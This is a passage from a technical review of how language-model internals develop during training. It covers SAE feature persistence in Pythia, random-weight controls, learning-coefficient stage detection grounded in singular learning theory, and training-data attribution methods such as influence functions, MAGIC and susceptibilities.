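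| Features ablated | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad but less persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

A rise of 0.90 means that the probability of the correct next token falls, on a geometric average, to about 40% of what it was. The rise was largest for the persistent features in both models, but in Pythia-160M the intervals for the two broad groups overlap widely. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but if the two measurements were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from roughly −0.16 to 0.82, which includes zero. A comparison on the same passages of text might give a narrower interval, but Stecher and colleagues don't report one. The rise for the leaves in Pythia-160M was indistinguishable from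 zero, so the 91-fold ratio they emphasise between the persistent features and the leaves means little.

In Pythia-410M, removing the persistent features clearly hurt performance more than removing either comparison group. But removing the leaves, which rarely last long, hurt performance more than removing the less persistent broad features. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a feature's place in the hierarchy and its persistence together explain its importance. It also means that the leaves cannot serve as the intended near-zero baseline.

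Firing rate may explain some of these results. A feature that is active on a fifth of tokens has more opportunities to affect the loss than one active on a hundredth. Stecher and colleagues matched the leaves for firing rate but matched the broad, less persistent features only for layer, position in the hierarchy and approximate number. They also found that how widely a feature fired at step 1,000 was one of the best predictors of whether it would persist. The persistent features may therefore have affected the loss more than the other broad features simply because they were active more often. The leaves in Pythia-410M are some evidence that firing rate isn't the whole explanation, since they affected the loss less than half as much as the persistent features did.

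The effect of ablating persistent features also depends on which ones are ablated. In Pythia-160M, 19 of the 51 responded mainly to text such as broken characters, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean, and pieces of HTML, or had no clear interpretation. Ablating just those raised the loss by 0.91, with a very wide interval from 0.06 to 2.55. Ablating the other 32, which had clearer meanings such as discourse markers and word endings, raised it by 0.001. Stecher and colleagues argue that the result holds even without the 19 features, but the 0.001 increase means that it does not hold in this model.

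The SAEs received little training. The stated settings, 4,000 steps of 64 activations, amount to 256,000 activations, though an appendix gives 128,000 tokens. Ge and colleagues used 800 million tokens for their crosscoders. In one late layer of Pythia-410M, replacing the activations with their average lowered the model's performance, and the SAE's reconstruction recovered only about a third of that loss. The researchers measured how much further each ablation lowered performance after reconstruction had already lowered it. They did repeat the analysis with other random seeds and with more training. The number of persistent features varied by no more than 12% between seeds, and the gap between the two broad groups in Pythia-410M appeared every time. They don't report the same for Pythia-160M.

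Stecher and colleagues also separate what activates a feature from the direction it adds to the activations. What activates the persistent features is largely settled by step 1,000, while their directions change over most of training. When the researchers put the directions from step 1,000 back into the SAE for the finished network, the loss rose by 0.96 in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than when they removed the features altogether. They attribute most of the features' importance to the later adjustment of direction. But the replacement both removes the right direction and adds a wrong one, so the rise in loss does not measure the value of the adjustment alone. The finding that the directions keep changing fits well with the rotation that Ge and colleagues observed.

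Finally, Stecher and colleagues used each feature's activity at step 1,000 to predict whether it would persist. In Pythia-160M, the predictor ranked a feature that would persist above one that would not about 80% of the time. That is well above chance, but persistent features are so rare that only four of the 37 highest-ranked features persisted. Anyone using the predictor early in training to pick features for close study would mostly pick ones that do not persist.

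### The untrained network as a control

About a third of the persistent features were already weakly active at step 0, before any training. Pythia-160M had more active features at step 0 (3,327) than at the end of training (2,408). An SAE can find a lot of structure in a network with random weights, so researchers need to know what it finds there before they call a feature learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on the finished models, on the step 0 checkpoints and on models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of a similar size. As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that repeats of the same word had different vectors.

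They scored the features with a common automated method. A language model reads examples of text that activates a feature and describes what the feature responds to. It then sees new examples with some tokens marked and judges, from the description alone, whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. The difference was larger in the smallest models. The control with inconsistent vectors scored close to chance.

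A random network can do well on this test because it treats each word consistently. The word "dog" starts as the same vector every time, and the same random weights then transform it, so an SAE can learn a feature for "dog" that is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve structure already in the text and may even amplify it, but they don't determine which effect explains their results.

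They did find a simple measure that separates trained from random networks. If p_t is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, its entropy is

H = −Σ_t p_t log₂ p_t

A feature that responds only to "dog" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where features responded to more varied words. It was generally lower in random models, because their features mostly responded to only one or a few tokens. A feature that responds to unrelated words at random also has high entropy, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract. The control with inconsistent vectors had high entropy throughout for a similar reason.

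The result makes a convincing description weak evidence that the network learned the feature, but it does not show that features from trained models are meaningless. Researchers studying training can use the step 0 checkpoint as an easy control, comparing a feature with what was there at the start. However, Heap and colleagues found that models with random weights of a realistic size resembled trained models more closely than step 0 models did, so they are a stricter control. Ge and colleagues address part of this problem by separating features that exist at the start from those that form later. Stecher and colleagues report how many persistent features had precursors at step 0, but they do not separate these features from the rest in their ablation tests.

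### What only the checkpoints can show

The final weights do not show that another head used to copy the name, or that a feature responded to plural nouns long before the model could handle a phrase between the subject and the verb. Comparing checkpoints can also reveal changes that do not show up in the loss. Stecher and colleagues found 612 active features in the last layer of Pythia-160M at step 80,000 but only 39 at step 120,000, while the model's loss on new text continued to improve. Training the SAE for longer did not bring the features back, and direct measurements showed that the activations had collapsed into far fewer dimensions. A researcher with only the final checkpoint would see that the layer was unusual but not that it had once been much like the others.

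With several checkpoints, researchers can also find out how long an explanation remains true. This matters because developers often continue to train a model after someone has studied it. Researchers can identify the name-mover heads from one checkpoint, but they need later ones to learn whether the same heads still have that role after several thousand more steps.

The claim that history reveals how much a feature matters now is different, because Stecher and colleagues measured the harm from removing features on the finished network and used history only to choose which features to remove. Someone without the earlier checkpoints might have found an equally important group by choosing features with frequent or large activations. The results from Pythia-410M justify a fairer test. Researchers could use everything measurable at the final checkpoint to predict the harm from ablating many different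 groups of features, then see whether adding the features' persistence improves the predictions.

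## Detecting stages of training from the loss landscape

Researchers who want to follow a plural feature or a name-mover head through training have to know what to look for or sort through thousands of features. Developmental interpretability tries to detect that a network is changing before anyone knows what is changing. It uses Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies how many nearby settings of a model's weights do almost equally well.

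Many people use "developmental interpretability" for any study of a network across checkpoints. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, a research organisation behind the programme, calls that wider activity "interpretability over time". It is older, doesn't need singular learning theory, and includes the work with crosscoders and circuit searches. Hoogland reserves "developmental interpretability" for a particular method, which *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also follows. Researchers model training as an idealised Bayesian learner, which is hard to run but easier to describe mathematically. They use singular learning theory to predict how such a learner would develop, then look for the predicted pattern in networks trained by gradient descent. Barez and colleagues also list interpretability over time and developmental interpretability as separate research orientations.

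### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Suppose a model multiplies its input by a weight w₁ and then by a weight w₂. The weights (2, 3), (1, 6) and (6, 1) all multiply the input by 6, so we couldn't distinguish them with any amount of data. Roughly speaking, a model is singular if some changes to its weights leave its predictions the same. Neural networks are singular, so ordinary statistical theory, which assumes that different weights give different predictions, doesn't apply to them.

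The learning coefficient measures how much freedom the weights have. Suppose a single weight w has a best value of 0, and e is a small tolerance. If the loss is w², it stays below e when w lies between −e^(1/2) and e^(1/2), a region of width 2e^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, the region has width 2e^(1/4). Reducing e from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the first region from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from about 0.63 to 0.2. The exponents, 1/2 and 1/4, are the learning coefficients. Making the loss steeper by multiplying it by a constant doesn't change them. For example, the region for 100w² is ten times narrower than for w², but its width is still proportional to e^(1/2).

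With many weights, the width becomes a volume. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient λ of a minimum θ* by

V(e) ≈ c e^λ (log 1/e)^{m−1}

where V(e) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within e of the loss at θ*, c is a constant, and m is a whole number that is 1 in the simplest cases. If the loss is w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴, the coefficient is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. A weight that makes no difference adds nothing. When the loss multiplies the weights together the contributions don't simply add up, and w₁²w₂⁴ has a coefficient of only 1/4.

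Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as a measure of complexity. If m is 1, halving a small tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying the smaller region takes λ more bits. A network with a low λ is simple in that its weights need less precision to stay within the tolerance.

### Estimating the coefficient at one checkpoint

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead disturb the weights at random and record how much the loss rises:

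λ̂ = nβ (E[L(θ)] − L(θ*))

Here L is the average loss on n examples, β controls how far the disturbances go, and E is the average over settings θ drawn with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ L(θ) − (γ/2) ‖θ − θ*‖²)

Settings with low loss are more likely to be drawn, and γ keeps the draws close to θ*. The one-weight examples show why the formula works. With nβ = 100 and no pull from γ, the average of w² over the draws is 0.005, and multiplying by 100 gives 1/2. For w⁴, the average is 0.0025, and the same multiplication gives 1/4.

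To draw the settings, the sampler starts at the checkpoint and repeats a step much like gradient descent:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − (η/2) [nβ ∇L_t(θ_t) + γ(θ_t − θ*)] + noise

The gradient on a small batch moves the weights towards a lower loss, the second term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and random noise of variance η keeps them moving. This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a version that adapts the step size, as many optimisers do. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) sets γ so that the draws cover the volume around one minimum without including neighbouring minima.

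Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps and whose true coefficients can be calculated. It was accurate on networks with up to 100 million weights. *From Global to Local* (2025) later used networks with known coefficients to benchmark samplers. Lau and colleagues also trained the image classifier ResNet18 with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower coefficients and better test accuracy, although most runs ended with a training loss near zero. The coefficient therefore distinguished between networks with similar training losses.

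Estimating the coefficient does not require training history. The estimate depends on one set of weights and a set of data on which to compute the loss, so two networks with identical weights have the same coefficient even if they were trained differently. To follow a network over time, researchers must repeat the estimate at many checkpoints.

### Why the theory predicts stages

A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one set of weights. It gives every setting a probability and revises the probabilities as examples arrive. Watanabe's central result approximates how it weighs one region of settings against another. After n examples, a region around θ* has a probability roughly proportional to e^(−F), where

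F = nL(θ*) + λ log n

F is called the free energy, and the learner is more likely to settle in regions where it is low. The first term penalises poor fit and the second penalises complexity. Because n grows much faster than log n, fit matters more as the data accumulate.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.3 and a coefficient of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.2 and a coefficient of 30.

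| Examples | F of the simple solution | F of the complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 369 | 407 |
| 2,000 | 676 | 628 |

The two are equal when n / log n is the difference in coefficients divided by the difference in losses, 20 / 0.1 = 200, which happens at about 1,457 examples. The switch is quick because the probabilities depend exponentially on F. At 1,400 examples the simple region is still about 130 times as probable as the complex one, but by 1,500 the complex region is about 40 times as probable as the simple one. A learner of this kind spends long periods in one region and then moves abruptly to another, typically one with a lower loss and a higher coefficient.

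### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for such stages in two networks. One was a language model with about 3 million weights, two attention layers and no MLPs. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned a regression task, predicting the next output of a hidden linear rule from example inputs and outputs in its context. To estimate the coefficient at each checkpoint of the language model, they ran 20 samplers for 200 steps each, which took about 200 GPU hours over the whole run. They smoothed the curve of estimates and placed a stage boundary wherever it levelled off, then looked for changes inside the network that matched each stage.

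| Model | Steps | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Learns common longer sequences and starts using token positions |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads increasingly attend to the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer induction heads form, and in-context learning improves |
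| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the context |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples in the context |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, while many normalisation weights fall to zero |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | The same collapse spreads to earlier layers |

Each model also had a final stage in which they found no significant change. They repeated the training with five random seeds. The regression model went through the same five stages every time. The language model's first four stages were also the same in every run, but its last stage split further in three runs.

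The coefficient's main advantage is that researchers can use it before they understand the mechanism. Nanda and colleagues had to work out the Fourier algorithm before they could track it, whereas Hoogland and colleagues computed one curve and used it to decide where to look. But their language model was not a blind test, because they chose an architecture in which earlier researchers had already found induction heads, and they knew which measurements to take. Anyone who tracks enough quantities will probably find one that changes in any given stretch of training. Two of the four boundaries in the regression model were also clearly visible in the loss. The agreement between seeds is therefore the most useful result, because it makes it unlikely that noise in the estimates produced the main boundaries.

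Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the threshold for calling the curve flat. They did not intervene on the coefficient to see whether the network's structure would change, and they leave the search for a causal connection to future work. The paper's title no longer contains the word "drives".

Stage boundaries alone also don't show when a structure begins to form. In the second stage, the heads that would later make up the induction circuit started to read from and write to shared directions, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs changed.

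### Single heads and falling coefficients

A coefficient for the whole network doesn't show where in the network a change is happening. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates one for each attention head in the same kind of two-layer model. For each estimate, the sampler disturbs only that head's weights. Researchers can also compute the loss on a particular kind of text, such as code, to see what data the head's weights matter for.

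The curves for different heads started out alike and diverged during training. By the end, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction heads and heads that match brackets, had lower coefficients than heads that had memorised many short sequences of tokens, so a high coefficient doesn't identify the heads that mechanistic interpretability researchers would find most interesting. The difference fits the interpretation of the coefficient as a measure of complexity, since a copying rule takes less information to specify than a long list of phrases.

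A new structure can even make the coefficient fall. *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* found that it decreased as the heads specialised in a small transformer trained on an algorithmic task. Hoogland and colleagues could not explain why it fell during the third stage of their language model's training. It also fell in the third and fourth stages of their regression model, and they suspect this was partly because the normalisation weights collapsed, which left the output insensitive to many other weights.

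The free-energy formula allows for such falls, since a lower λ at the same loss also lowers F. But the standard account of stages predicts that λ will rise, and Hoogland and colleagues say there is still no full theory of the falls. Until there is one, a change in either direction can count as a stage, which makes the theory harder to test than the example of the two solutions suggests.

### Reinforcement learning

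The clearest test of the predicted rise comes from reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) replaces the loss with regret, the gap between a policy's expected reward and the best possible reward. It proves a version of the free-energy formula for regret under an extra condition, which holds, for example, when actions have predictable effects and the network can represent the best policy.

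The experiment used a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. In the runs used to compare coefficients, the cheese was placed in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. Many networks learned in three phases. First they moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Then they headed reliably for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally they went straight to the cheese.

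At each transition the regret dropped sharply and the estimated coefficient rose, a pattern that Elliott and colleagues call opposing staircases. Across 25 networks, the average estimate was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. The standard deviations in the last two phases were large, at 47 and 85, but the differences between phases were larger. During the third phase the coefficient drifted down, although the policy hardly changed.

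These results support the theory's qualitative prediction in a setting where the researchers could calculate the regret exactly. They do not show that stages are inevitable, because Elliott and colleagues chose the settings that most often produced two transitions, and under some other settings the networks skipped the second phase. The simpler solution may matter because a network stopped in the second phase looks competent whenever the cheese is in the corner, even though it has not learned to seek cheese.

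### The largest models

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) report in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that others have applied the coefficient and related measures to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a reward model with 9 billion. Nobody had compared those estimates with a mechanism identified by another method. The largest model with such a comparison is Pythia-1B, which Ji and colleagues studied themselves.

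Ji and colleagues chose the task of closing nested brackets. After "( [", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "]". Pythia-1B is right only about 60% of the time on four types of bracket, mostly because it often predicts another opening bracket instead. They first used interventions to find a circuit for the task. Then they measured the loss landscape around each of the model's 144 heads and MLPs at all 154 checkpoints.

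The standard sampler failed at this scale. With the usual settings for γ, it moved each weight by several times the weight's size, which changed the model's predictions. With γ large enough to prevent this, the draws depended almost entirely on γ. Ji and colleagues therefore restricted their draws to a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same. Some earlier estimates for large models may still be right, but anyone relying on one would want to know how far its draws had moved.

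They also asked whether the estimate contains more than ordinary curvature. If the loss near the checkpoint is quadratic, with curvature μ_i in direction i, then

λ̂ = ½ Σ_i nβμ_i / (nβμ_i + γ)

In the practical estimate, a steep direction contributes nearly 1/2, which matches the theory. But a shallow direction with nβμ_i = γ contributes 1/4, the same as a w⁴ direction would in theory. The estimate therefore depends on steepness, although the true coefficient does not.

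This casts doubt on an earlier argument for the coefficient. Hoogland and colleagues had found that two common measures of curvature missed three of the four boundaries in their regression model. But a few very steep directions dominate both measures, while the estimate of the coefficient also counts many shallower ones. The comparison shows that the estimate differs from those two measures, but the full set of curvatures might have revealed the same boundaries.

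In Pythia-1B, changes in a component's total curvature from one checkpoint to the next correlated with changes in its causal effect on the task (median 0.51 after controlling for other factors), and this held on new inputs. Most of the correlation came from a trend that the whole model shared, so it was better evidence of when the model was changing than of which component was responsible. A count of the directions that the data constrain, which is closer to the learning coefficient, was more specific to individual components, but it did not track the growth of circuit components that had already formed.

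### Are these phase transitions?

Researchers often call a sudden drop in the loss a phase transition, a term from physics for changes such as water freezing. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), which develops a Bayesian theory of attention heads that copy tokens, explains that a phase transition in the strict physical sense exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system. In a finite system, the change is steep but smooth.

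An S-shaped learning curve is weak evidence of distinct stages in training. If an ability grows in proportion both to its current strength and to the room left for improvement, it will rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even though the same rule applies throughout. Plotting training time on a logarithmic scale can also make a slow change late in training look sudden. Barez and colleagues add that a sharp change in the loss doesn't require an abrupt change in any one component.

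Defenders of the programme can accept all this, because they mean something different by "phase transition". In singular learning theory, the term refers to a change in which region has the highest posterior probability, as in the example of the two solutions. This change also happens over a range of n and becomes sharp only in a limit. The definition is reasonable, but because it depends on competition between two distinct regions rather than on steepness, a steep loss curve alone can't show a phase transition. Researchers also need evidence of two competing solutions, such as the separate policies in the cheese experiment.

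The other objection is that gradient descent is not Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner considers all settings of the weights at once, so it can shift its probability from one region to a distant one. A network has only one setting at a time, so it has to pass through the regions in between and may get stuck on the way. The theory is also stated in terms of the number of examples, while training is measured in steps. Elliott and colleagues convert between the two only roughly, by multiplying the number of steps by the batch size.

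They reply that they use the Bayesian account to generate predictions, which experiments can then test. A 2023 study of small autoencoders by Zhongtian Chen and colleagues proposed more precisely that whenever gradient descent jumps between two plateaus, a Bayesian learner should make a corresponding switch once it has seen a certain amount of data. Both kinds of learner made rapid transitions in those autoencoders. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how the two kinds of transition are related in larger networks.

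Another reply, in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), is to stop comparing training as a whole to Bayesian learning and treat the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as a small Bayesian model, regardless of how training got there. This justifies sampling around a checkpoint to find out how tightly the data constrain its weights. Predicting the next stage requires the further assumption that gradient descent moves between regions roughly as a Bayesian learner would.

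Even measuring the coefficient during training goes beyond the established theory. The coefficient is defined at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. A sampler that starts there might find lower losses nearby, which could make the estimate negative. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates by pulling the sampler strongly enough towards the checkpoint, but they regard why this works as an open problem.

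## Tracing internal structure to the training data

A biologist explaining an animal's trait looks at the environment in which the animal grew up. For a network, the nearest equivalent is the training data. A learning coefficient can show that a network is changing, but not which examples are responsible. Training data attribution estimates how a measured quantity, such as the loss on one sentence or the attention of one head, would differ if the training data had been different. Removing each example in turn and retraining would measure this directly, but it would take one training run per example, so most methods estimate the answer from an existing network.

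### Removing one number from an average

The influence function is an estimate of this kind from classical statistics. Suppose training has found weights θ* that minimise the total loss, so the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. If example z gets a little extra weight ε, the minimum moves by Δθ to where the gradients balance again. For a small change,

H Δθ + ε ∇ℓ_z(θ*) = 0

Here ℓ_z is the loss on z, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Solving for Δθ, dividing by ε and multiplying by the gradient of the measured quantity f gives the rate at which f changes:

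I(z, f) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_z(θ*)

In the simplest case, a single weight θ estimates the mean of 1, 2 and 6. If the loss on each number z is ½(θ − z)², the total loss is lowest at θ = 3. The gradient of the loss on 6 is then 3 − 6 = −3. Each number adds 1 to the second derivative of the total loss, so H = 3. Here f is θ itself, so its gradient is 1. The influence of the 6 is therefore −1 × ⅓ × (−3) = 1. Removing the 6 lowers its weight in the total loss from 1 to 0, so the formula predicts that the estimate will fall from 3 to 2. It actually falls to 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

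The error arises because the formula approximates a curve with a straight line. When the 6 has weight w, the estimate is (3 + 6w) / (2 + w), and its slope is 9 / (2 + w)². The slope rises from 1 at w = 1 to 2.25 at w = 0, because the other two numbers make up more of the total weight as w falls. The formula uses H = 3 throughout, but H is 2 once the 6 is removed. With a million numbers this would hardly matter, since removing one would change H from 1,000,000 to 999,999.

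Deep networks create problems for influence functions that more data does not fix. The loss has flat directions, such as when two weights change but their product stays the same. The curvature along these directions is zero, so H has no inverse. Researchers usually add a constant to H's diagonal, which makes the calculation possible but also changes the result. Training also often stops before reaching a minimum, and in a large model H has too many entries to compute exactly. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar in language models, therefore interprets them as measuring how the trained model's preferences respond to extra weight on a sentence. It does not treat them as direct predictions of how the model would change if it were retrained without that sentence.

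### Two questions about one example

Even a perfect method needs a precise question, and Biderman and colleagues distinguish two that researchers often confuse. The first is what would happen if somebody removed an example, reshuffled the rest and retrained. The second is how the example affected this particular model, holding the actual training run fixed. The answers can differ because later training data has more influence.

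The three numbers illustrate this too. Suppose a learner starts at 0, sees each number once, and moves halfway towards it each time.

| Order | Final estimate | Without the 6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6 | 3.625 | 1.25 | 2.375 |
| 6, 2, 1 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

Averaged over all six possible orders, the difference is 1.5, which happens to match the exact change in the mean. This average describes the training recipe: it is how much lower the estimate of a new learner with an unknown order would be, on average, without the 6. For the particular training history 1, 2, 6, the 6 accounts for 2.375 of the learner's estimate.

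*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) makes the same distinction by splitting an attribution method's error into a part that a better method could reduce and a part that comes from the randomness of training, which no method can remove by looking at the data alone. If the researcher fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, the second part disappears, and a method can in principle predict exactly how this model would have turned out.

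### Following the actual run

MAGIC calculates influence by working backwards through the run. Let Δ_t be the effect on f of a small change to the weights just before step t, with all the later batches as they were. For plain gradient descent,

Δ_t = (I − ηH_t) Δ_{t+1}

influence of z = −η Σ_t Δ_{t+1} · ∇ℓ_z(θ_t)

where I is the identity matrix, H_t is the Hessian for the batch at step t, and the sum covers the steps whose batch contained z. In the order 1, 2, 6, the learner is at 1.25 when the 6 arrives, so the gradient is −4.75. With η = 0.5 and nothing after it, the influence is 0.5 × 4.75 = 2.375. If the 6 comes first, the gradient is −6, but the two later steps each halve its effect, which gives 0.75. Both match the table. The method never inverts H and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, but it needs the initial weights and every batch in order.

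Ilyas and Engstrom tested their method by repeatedly removing a random 1% of the training data, retraining, and comparing the predicted losses with the true ones. For ResNet-9, a small image classifier, the rank correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, which they fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older methods, which predict the average over training runs, but correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 are high in their own right. The predictions became less accurate when the researchers removed more of the data, up to 20%, as expected of a linear approximation.

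The method needs a separate backward pass for each measured quantity, and each pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. The training procedure must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard procedures don't. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the method can't attribute anything to the data in those steps, which is a drawback for studying structure that forms early. The language model tests also involved only fine-tuning, so they provide little evidence about pretraining, when most of the features described in earlier sections formed.

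### Measuring a head instead of an answer

In all these tests, f was the loss on a test example, but it can be any number that varies smoothly with the weights, including one that describes an internal component. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) applies influence functions to attention heads in this way. For a previous-token head, f is the average share of attention that the head gives to the preceding token. For an induction head, f is how much the head's output directly raises the score of the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. The calculation considers only the head's own weights, so it leaves out cases in which a training example affects an induction head by changing the earlier head it depends on.

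Finding the influential examples doesn't necessarily explain the component. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked three approximations of the influence function by retraining GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data, using 68 million to 5.6 billion training tokens. They looked at grammatical phenomena and factual knowledge. The examples with high influence were relevant on average, but they did not always have the property being studied, and the kind of relevance varied between settings. A researcher who looks for what a head's top examples have in common could easily miss why they mattered.

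SAE features raise a further difficulty, because f has to mean the same thing in both networks. Researchers can measure attention to the previous token in a retrained model even if a different head now performs it. A feature is harder to match because its direction can differ between runs, just as it can between checkpoints. A small change to a single run is less likely to move the direction far, so it is easier to study how an example affected a feature in one run than how it would affect the feature on average across runs.

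### How a component responds to the data

Another way around the inverse of H is to disturb the weights near a checkpoint, as in estimating the learning coefficient, and record how two quantities vary together:

I_B(z, f) = −Cov(ℓ_z, f)

Giving z more weight would make settings with a high loss on z less probable, so the average of f would fall if f tends to be high at those settings. In the example of the mean of 1, 2 and 6, the draws have a mean of 3 and a variance of ⅓, and the covariance between ½(θ − 6)² and θ is −1. The influence is the negative of this covariance, so it is again 1, and calculating it this way doesn't require an inverse.

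A susceptibility, which Baker and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea to one component of a network. For component C and a token y that follows context x, it is

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L)

where φ_C is the rise in loss when the sampler disturbs only C's weights, ℓ_xy is the loss on that token and L is the average loss. It measures how the component would respond if the data contained slightly more of y after x. One value for each attention head gives every token a response profile.

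*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) computed these profiles for 780,000 tokens in context, using Pythia-14M, and grouped similar profiles into 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication and for emphasis fell into different clusters, while "will", "must" and "should" after a subject fell into the same one. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the clusters and people reviewed the labels. In a random sample of 30, most clusters had a single theme that described more than 90% of their members. The clusters also remained coherent when measured in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion weights, though clustering the profiles from those models from scratch produced fewer clusters, between 241 and 358.

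Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched an SAE feature. Gordon and colleagues caution against relying heavily on this figure because several features can be active on a token that belongs to only one cluster. The features also came from a different model, Pythia-70M, so a match shows that both models respond to the same pattern in text, possibly in different ways. Some clusters contain just one token, such as the comma in a list of email addresses. Heap and colleagues found that even random networks yield features for single tokens, so matches with these clusters are weak evidence of learned structure.

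A more basic limit is that a susceptibility, like the learning coefficient, depends on the current weights and the data used to measure it, not on the network's history. It predicts how a component would respond if the data changed now, but it does not establish whether similar data produced the component during training.

### Influence that changes during training

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* takes up that question by measuring influence at many checkpoints. It starts from the idea in singular learning theory that a learner can switch between two solutions. If the solutions have probabilities π and 1 − π, the covariance between the losses on two examples includes the term

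π(1 − π) d_i d_j

where d_i and d_j are the differences in average loss between the solutions. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 halfway through the switch and 0.09 when one solution has a probability of 0.9. Influence should therefore peak during a transition, most strongly for the examples on which the two solutions disagree. It may also change sign.

The researchers first tested this on a small linear network that learned the properties of eight objects. The network learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then individual species. Training on "dog" helped it with "sparrow" while it was learning what animals have in common, but hurt once it had to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" gave a similar pattern over time, but the researchers had chosen the sampler settings that best matched the retraining results, so the agreement is less independent than it looks.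 In a more persuasive test, they removed "dog" for only 100 passes through the data at different points in training. Removing it around pass 3,000 harmed the network's learning of "cat" the most, and removing it around pass 6,000 helped the most. These points were close to the negative and positive peaks in the measured influence.

In Pythia-14M, opening and closing brackets had a positive influence on each other very early in training and a negative one later. The influence between tokens that complete a repeated sequence began to grow around step 128 and peaked roughly 30,000 steps later. The researchers interpret this early growth as the start of induction. But induction heads form around step 1,000 in most Pythia models, so the model may have been learning something simpler at first, such as common pairs of tokens. In an intervention that avoids this uncertainty, the researchers trained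 a small language model and gave repeated sequences extra weight at different times. The induction heads developed significantly faster when the extra weight came just as the induction circuit was starting to form than when it came earlier.

A single total for the whole run can hide such effects. If an example pushes f up by 3 early on and down by 3 later, its total influence is zero. That is correct for the finished model, but a researcher might conclude that the example never mattered. MAGIC computes its total by adding up a contribution from each step, so keeping the separate contributions would show when an example affected the final result. They would not show whether the example helped the network at the time, which *Influence Dynamics* measures.

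### Choosing data to produce a structure

If susceptibilities correctly predict how internal structure responds to the data, it should be possible to run the calculation in reverse. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the prediction as dμ = χ dh, where dh is a change in the weighting of the data and dμ is the resulting change in measures of internal structure. They then solve for the smallest change in the data that would produce a desired dμ:

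dh = χ† dμ

Here χ† is the pseudoinverse, which serves as an inverse when χ is not square.

Wang and Murfet first targeted the induction circuit in the 3-million-weight language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. Earlier work had found that one of the main patterns in this model's susceptibilities links repeated sequences in the text to the heads of the circuit. They used each token's score on this pattern to decide which tokens to reweight, and trained four new models at each setting. When the chosen tokens had a weight of zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. Doubling or quadrupling the weight made them form sooner, and models at the highest setting often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. The new result is that measurements on a trained model picked out the right tokens, since anyone who knows what induction heads do could have guessed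 that they need repeated text.

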